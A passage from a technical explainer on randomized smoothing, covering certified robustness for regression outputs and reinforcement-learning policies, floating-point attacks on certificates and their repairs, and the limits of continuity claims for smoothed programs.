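The smoothed program returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A ball is the set of all outputs within a given distance of some centre. Let A be the answer at the original input. Suppose the ball of radius R around A still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any change to the input of size up to r. The new answer, A′, is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the new outputs. That ball has radius at most R, because the ball around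 A already contains more than half of them. The two balls must share at least one output, since one contains more than half and the other at least half. Both A and A′ are within R of this shared output, so they are at most 2R apart.

To find R, we again ask a yes-or-no question, this time whether an output lies in the ball around A. For the share of outputs in the ball to stay above one half after the input moves by r, it has to start above Φ(r/σ). With r = σ, the ball must contain more than 84 per cent of the original noisy outputs, and with r = 2σ, more than 97.7 per cent. A few wild outputs don't affect the result, but the larger r is, the fewer there can be.

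For many distances, finding the smallest ball exactly would take too long. Kumar and Goldstein instead pick the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The resulting ball can be up to twice as large as necessary, which loosens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. The method also needs the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour is never shorter than the direct distance. A common measure of how similar two images look satisfies this only up to a factor of two, which loosens the guarantee to 10R.

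Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a program that draws a box around a face, with changes of up to 0.5 and σ set to half the size of the change. Their experiments took between one and three minutes per input. For the median of 50 photographs, the box under attack was guaranteed to overlap the original box by at least 80 per cent, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 4.2 per cent for object detectors, because Chiang and colleagues counted only boxes guaranteed to match the true position of an object. Kumar and Goldstein compared the smoothed program's answers with and without an attack, so a box that misses the face could still get a good certificate.

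### Programs that act repeatedly

A controller turns each observation into an action, which affects what it observes next. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the rule for choosing actions is called a policy. An attacker who can alter the observations may save most of the changes for a critical moment, such as when the ball approaches the paddle in a video game.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy sees it. They assume a limit on the attacker's total effort B, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the run. They certify the total reward, so individual actions may change.

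The theorem for classifiers doesn't cover this case, because the attacker can learn from earlier steps. The first action may reveal whether the noise raised or lowered the first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the next change. The altered observations over the whole run then no longer follow a Gaussian distribution shifted by a fixed amount.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the familiar formula still holds. If the smoothed policy reaches a target reward with probability p when there is no attack, it does so with probability at least

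Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

under any attack of total size B. For example, a policy that wins 95 per cent of its games must still win at least 74 per cent under attacks of size σ, but only 36 per cent under attacks of size 2σ.

Their proof works backwards from the end of the run. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of a change matters. The attacker can therefore move the budget planned for the last step into the step before it without doing less harm, and repeating this puts the whole budget into the first observation. The worst case is then a one-step game in which, as in the one-branch program, the policy compares one number with a threshold and gets the reward only on one side.

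At each step, a smoothed policy acts on a single noisy observation rather than taking a vote, so smoothing adds almost no computation while the policy runs. Most of the added computation comes earlier, when Kumar and colleagues play 10,000 complete games to estimate p. One round of the video game Pong took about 0.4 seconds, so this came to a little over an hour. The guarantee is for the average over many runs, and any single run can still go badly.

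One way to bound the average reward under attack is to bound the probability that the total reward exceeds each possible value, then combine these bounds. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes finding a lower bound on the average directly by solving an optimization problem.

Kumar and colleagues tested policies on one round of Pong, the video game Freeway, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a car up a hill. In Pong and pole balancing, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average reward was higher than the average reward an ordinary policy earned under an actual attack. The smoothed policies did much better under attack than guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues can't tell whether the guarantee is too low or their attack was too weak.

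The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has scored 21 goals. Suppose an attacker makes a change of size b in each of 25 rounds. The total effort is 5b, and the certificate has to allow for an attacker who puts all of it into the first observation and ruins every later round. In Pong, one round has little effect on the next, so no attack could do this. But the certificate doesn't use the rules of the game, and the policy can't play well with the amount of noise needed to cover 5b.

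### A limit on each step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the change at each step to ε instead. Over H steps, the total can then reach ε√H. If we treat the whole sequence of changes as one input, median smoothing applies to the total reward, and the median under attack is at least the original percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ). For ε = 0.1σ:

| Steps in the run | Guaranteed percentile |
|---|---|
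| 25 | 31st |
| 100 | 16th |
| 400 | 2.3rd |
| 2,500 | one run in 3.5 million |

Wu and colleagues prove this for a sequence of changes that doesn't depend on the noise. Kumar and colleagues' theorem, with B = ε√H, extends the result to attackers who adapt. Wu and colleagues also bound the mean reward, but this bound was much weaker in their experiments. It depends on the full range of possible rewards, and the slope limit they use is twice the smallest valid one.

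Wu and colleagues also certify each action, which avoids the dependence on √H. Their policies score every action by its estimated future reward and choose the one with the highest score. They average the scores over many noisy observations, rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and apply the same kind of radius formula as for a classifier. The certified radius depends on the range used for rescaling. If the best two actions have average scores of 6 and 4 and the possible range is 0 to 10, the action is safe against changes of up to 0.25σ. If the range is 0 to 100, the same scores certify only 0.10σ. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a sample of situations and cut off any score outside it.

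If ε is smaller than the certified radius at every step, the actions stay the same, and so does the reward if the game has no randomness. If some steps have smaller radii, the algorithm lists the actions an attacker could cause there and follows each one to the end of the game. The lowest reward it finds is the guaranteed minimum. This works for policies with few vulnerable steps, but 20 such steps with two possible actions each can produce about a million games. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by discarding unpromising branches and reusing earlier results.

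They applied their certificates to nine training methods, and the results depended heavily on the game. In Freeway, policies from the more robust methods tolerated noise of σ = 1.0, and for some of them the guaranteed reward equalled the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of ε. In Pong, most policies needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03, and the search guaranteed a non-zero reward only for small σ and a small range of ε. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell regularly as the ball moved back and forth.

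## Checking which object is continuous

Smoothing produces a new function, which may be continuous even if the system in use is not. Five questions help to check a claim that smoothing has made a program or classifier continuous.

### Which function does the proof cover?

The proofs apply to the smoothed function, and the original still has all its jumps. A smoothed classifier replaces the original, so the guarantee applies to the labels people receive. When smoothing is used to tune a program, however, the tuned program runs without it, so the guarantee no longer applies once the search is over.

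It also matters which input received the noise. In the gearbox search, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama added noise to the four shift speeds and not to the speed of the car. The smoothed cost is therefore continuous in the shift speeds, but the finished controller still stays in first gear at 13.99 and leaves it at 14. To smooth that response, we would have to add noise to the measured speed while the car is driving.

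A classifier's guarantee does not apply if someone certifies the smoothed version and then runs the original network once per image to save time. As with the bank's program, the original can return a different label from the smoothed version, even at the certified input.

### Does the output have to jump anyway?

Suppose a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog". On the straight line between them, the midpoint is labeled either "cat" or something else, so one half of the line has "cat" at one end and a different label at the other. We keep that half and divide it again. After 20 steps, the two ends are about a millionth of the original distance apart and still have different labels. If we continue, the ends converge to a single input that has both "cat" and other labels within every distance of it. The label jumps at that input, so there is no positive radius around it within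 which the label stays the same.

The same is true of any classifier that uses two or more labels on a connected set of inputs (one without gaps). Smoothing can move the jump but can't remove it. Brau and colleagues point out that in a Lipschitz network only the scores can be Lipschitz, not the label they select. For a smoothed classifier, the scores are the label probabilities. As the input approaches a boundary, the two highest probabilities approach each other and the certified radius falls to zero. Abstaining near the boundary doesn't help, since the output then jumps from "cat" to "abstain".

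(Brau and colleagues define a classifier as certifiable if a program can return a non-zero radius for any input. Taken literally, this excludes every classifier with a boundary in a connected space, so the definition needs an exception for inputs on the boundary.)

Two different digital images with 256 brightness levels are at least 1/255 apart, so every function on the set of such images is formally continuous. This includes an unsmoothed network that can be fooled by changing the brightness by one level. For such data, only the size of the certified radius is informative.

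A program that returns a number can avoid the jump because its mean output is continuous, but the jump comes back if later code rounds the mean to a whole gear or compares it with a threshold. The best setting can also jump, even when the cost has no jumps, because a search has to choose one point. For example, the cost (x² − 1)² + cx has one valley near x = 1 and another near x = −1. The lowest point is near 1 when c is slightly negative and near −1 when c is slightly positive. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 leaves both valleys in place. If c depended on a car's weight, a tiny change in weight could move the best setting from one valley to the other.

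### Does the code keep the property?

The exact smoothed function may be continuous even if the code that approximates it is not. In the 2010 interpreter, the only approximation that can introduce jumps is Restrict, the step that merges mixture components.

For example, suppose three equally likely routes give a variable y the means 0, x and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The interpreter may keep only two components, so it merges the two with the closest means. If x is just below 1, it merges 0 with x, leaving components at about 0.5 and 2. If x is just above 1, it merges x with 2, leaving components at 0 and about 1.5. The average of y is the same in both cases, so the merge doesn't cause a jump by itself. But if the program then tests y > 0.75, the probability of success is 0.54 just below x = 1 and 0.62 just above it, using the usual rule for the merged standard deviation. Without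 the merge, it would be 0.66 on both sides.

In the wheel experiment, such jumps were large with 30 components and almost gone with 150. The 2011 design of Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama also merges, but it does so while analysing the source code, before an input is chosen. It therefore uses the same simplified programs for every x, and their smoothed forms have no jumps.

Sampling also creates jumps. If we draw n noise values once and reuse them for every input, the estimate is an average of n shifted copies of the original function, each with its jumps intact. In a vote, each copy contributes either 0 or 1/n, so the estimated share is constant between jumps of at least 1/n. For the one-branch program with 100 draws and σ = 1, the jumps are about 0.025 apart near the threshold but about 2.3 apart three units away from it. A local search that compares points closer together than the jumps will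 usually find no difference between them.

Fixed draws are also risky if an attacker knows them. The 1 in 1,000 failure rate assumes the draws are independent of the input, but an attacker could search for an input on which these draws give the wrong majority.

Drawing new noise for every input removes the staircase but makes the output random. At the threshold, the share of 100 votes has a standard deviation of 0.05 even when the input doesn't change. Only the expected share is continuous. When Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, their procedure abstained 12 per cent of the time with 100 votes, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

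One way to stop attackers from forcing abstentions is to certify a smaller radius, within which the label keeps a clear lead rather than a bare majority. With two labels, the label's share is guaranteed to be at least 0.6 within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.51. Anywhere within the smaller radius, a vote of 1,000 copies would abstain only about once in a thousand attempts.

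#### Rounding

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the resulting rounding errors to construct a false certificate. Its classifier returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would return 1 for every input.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a is 0.824. If the input is a and the noise is 0.00123, the computer stores the noisy copy as 0.825. Subtracting a and adding it back gives 0.825 again, so the classifier returns 1. If the input is 0, the noisy copy is 0.00123. Subtracting a gives −0.823 after rounding, and adding it back gives 0.001 instead of 0.00123, so the classifier returns 0. The last digits of a noisy copy therefore show which input it came from.

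Voráček and Hein ran this test on an ordinary computer with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of a got the label 1, which certified a radius of 1.26 (the Clopper–Pearson bound would give 1.9). But only 46 per cent of the noisy copies of 0 got the label 1, so the smoothed label at 0 is different, even though 0 is only 0.82 from a.

The radius theorem relies on the overlap between the noise clouds of two nearby inputs, but on a computer this overlap can almost vanish. For most brightness values, Voráček and Hein found another value at most 2/255 away that could produce at most 99 per cent of the same noisy numbers. If two CIFAR-10 images differ in this way in 1,536 of their 3,072 numbers, the chance that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other is about 2 in 10 million, so 100,000 copies would probably include none.

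They used this to build a two-class classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Standard smoothing certified every image at radius 3, although each had an image with a different label within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test set in advance could combine such a classifier with a normal network to get excellent certificates on that set.

Their repair has two parts:

- Every noisy copy is rounded to a grid with steps of 1/255 before the network processes it. The rounding counts as part of the original classifier, just as denoising does.
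- Software for Gaussian noise makes rounding errors of its own, so the repaired procedure doesn't use it. It calculates the probability of every grid value to high precision and picks one with a random 64-bit integer. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that even one number is wrong is below 0.000004.

With this procedure, the certificate in the small example shrinks to 0.6, which is less than the true distance. On ordinary networks the procedure makes hardly any difference. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0 per cent, compared with 60.2 per cent for the standard procedure, or one image in 500. Reusing the same noise for all images, it took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure. With new noise for each image, it took 31.7 seconds. Each certificate is still valid when the noise is reused, but failures on different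 images are no longer independent.

Rounding can also make the calculated radius slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploit this by moving an input straight towards the boundary by the certified distance, then trying many neighbouring stored values. For random linear classifiers, where the distance formula is exact, about half of the attacks changed the label with a change to the input that ordinary software measured as no larger than the radius. When a guaranteed upper bound on the size of the change also had to be within the radius, about 5 per cent succeeded. Against randomized smoothing on handwritten digits, they report success rates of up to 21.11 per cent by the looser standard, although the certificates allowed a failure rate of only 0.1 per cent.

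Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. The error reached about 1,000 in one linear classifier that Jin and colleagues constructed. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range sure to contain the exact result. The lower end of the range for the radius then becomes the certified radius. With this change, none of their attacks on random linear classifiers succeeded.

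Interval arithmetic on the radius formula would not fix Voráček and Hein's example, because the noisy copies are already misleading before the vote. A careful smoothed classifier therefore needs the grid as well as interval arithmetic. For programs, the soundness proof for the 2011 interpreter also assumes exact arithmetic, so its interval would need outward rounding to be a reliable bound. But a search can usually ignore errors this small.

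### What did the average erase?

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama give the example of a program that returns 1 if x = 0 and 0 otherwise. With Gaussian noise added, the input is exactly 0 with probability 0, so the smoothed program returns 0 everywhere for every σ. They state that as σ shrinks, the smoothed program approaches the original except on a set of inputs with zero volume. In this example, that set is the single input x = 0, where the smoothed program returns 0 instead of 1 however small σ is.

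If the 1 represents a crash, such as a division by zero, anyone who checks only the smoothed program will miss the bug. Representing the crash by a million instead of 1 doesn't help, because a single point contributes nothing to the average, whatever its value.

A bug is easier to recover when the set of inputs that trigger it has positive volume, even if that volume is small. Suppose a program fails whenever x is within 0.001 of 5. At x = 5 with σ = 1, the smoothed failure rate is only 0.0008. If we record the damage from a failure as a million, the smoothed damage there is about 800, which a search would detect. Reducing σ to 0.001 would raise the failure rate to 0.68. But these remedies work only if someone evaluates the smoothed program near x = 5, so proving safety requires analyzing the original program, as FERMAT does in its final check.

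The approximate interpreter can return a nonzero value where exact smoothing gives 0. The 2010 programming language has no test for equality, so a programmer has to write x = 0 as "not x > 0 and not 0 > x". If the interpreter multiplies the two probabilities, as it does for "and", it returns Φ(x/σ)(1 − Φ(x/σ)), which is 0.25 at x = 0. The same error might explain some of the surprisingly deep valleys in the wheel experiment, where the target was only 0.00002 radians wide. Treating the target's two limits as separate tests would lower the smoothed cost from almost 10 to 7.5. This explanation is only a guess, since the paper also has an exact rule for intervals.

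For a classifier, the purpose of smoothing is to remove small regions. Suppose the original network mislabels every image within distance 1 of a CIFAR-10 photograph. With σ = 0.5, the chance that a noisy copy of the photograph lands in that ball is below 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰, so these errors don't affect the vote. An attacker who finds one of them has fooled the original network but not the smoothed classifier. Smoothing also removes small regions with correct labels, which is the loss of accuracy described earlier.

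### Is the average finite, and does its slope help?

A program that returns 1000x is continuous, and smoothing leaves it unchanged because the noise averages out. Its slope is still 1,000, so an input error of 0.01 still changes the output by 10. Smoothing a continuous program averages its slopes over nearby inputs, so it flattens the program only where steep rises and falls cancel. For example, the slope of sin(1000x) oscillates between 1,000 and −1,000. Smoothing multiplies this wave by e^(−(1000σ)²/2), which reduces its height from 1 to about 0.000004 for σ = 0.005.

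The average may not even exist. Consider a program that starts with y = 2 and squares y about x times: once if x is above 0 and at most 1, twice if x is above 1 and at most 2, and so on. It finishes on every input. This is what each possible number of squarings contributes to the average at x = 0 with σ = 1:

| Squarings | Output | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
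| 1 | 4 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.021 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.0013 | 86 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 0.000031 | 135,000 |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10¹² |

The contributions keep growing, so the average is infinite. The same happens for every x and every positive σ, because each squaring doubles the number of digits in the output, and the bell curve doesn't fall fast enough to compensate.

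In their 2010 paper, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama allow multiplication and loops. They assume that every program finishes and that its output has a well-defined probability distribution. This program meets both conditions, but its average is infinite. The 2011 paper allows only linear assignments, but the same problem can occur. One loop can double a number m about x times, and a second loop can then run m times, doubling y each time, so y grows just as fast. The claim that a smoothed program has derivatives of every order therefore needs the extra condition that the average is finite.

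The approximate methods give no clear warning. With noise on x alone, the 2010 interpreter would stop the loop early and return about 4.5. An average of 1,000 sampled runs would usually be below 1,000, while an average of 100,000 runs would usually be above 40,000. Adding runs would make the estimate less stable.

A classifier's votes can't cause either problem. Each vote is 0 or 1, so the average always exists and its slope is at most 0.40/σ. Averaging a network's raw scores doesn't have these guarantees, because the scores may have no fixed range. For both scores and programs, we can restore the guarantees by limiting the output. If the squaring program returns 1,000 whenever y is larger than that, its outputs lie between 2 and 1,000, and its smoothed slope is at most about 400/σ. However, the smoothed program then no longer distinguishes a run that ends at 65,536 from one that ends at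 10¹⁹.
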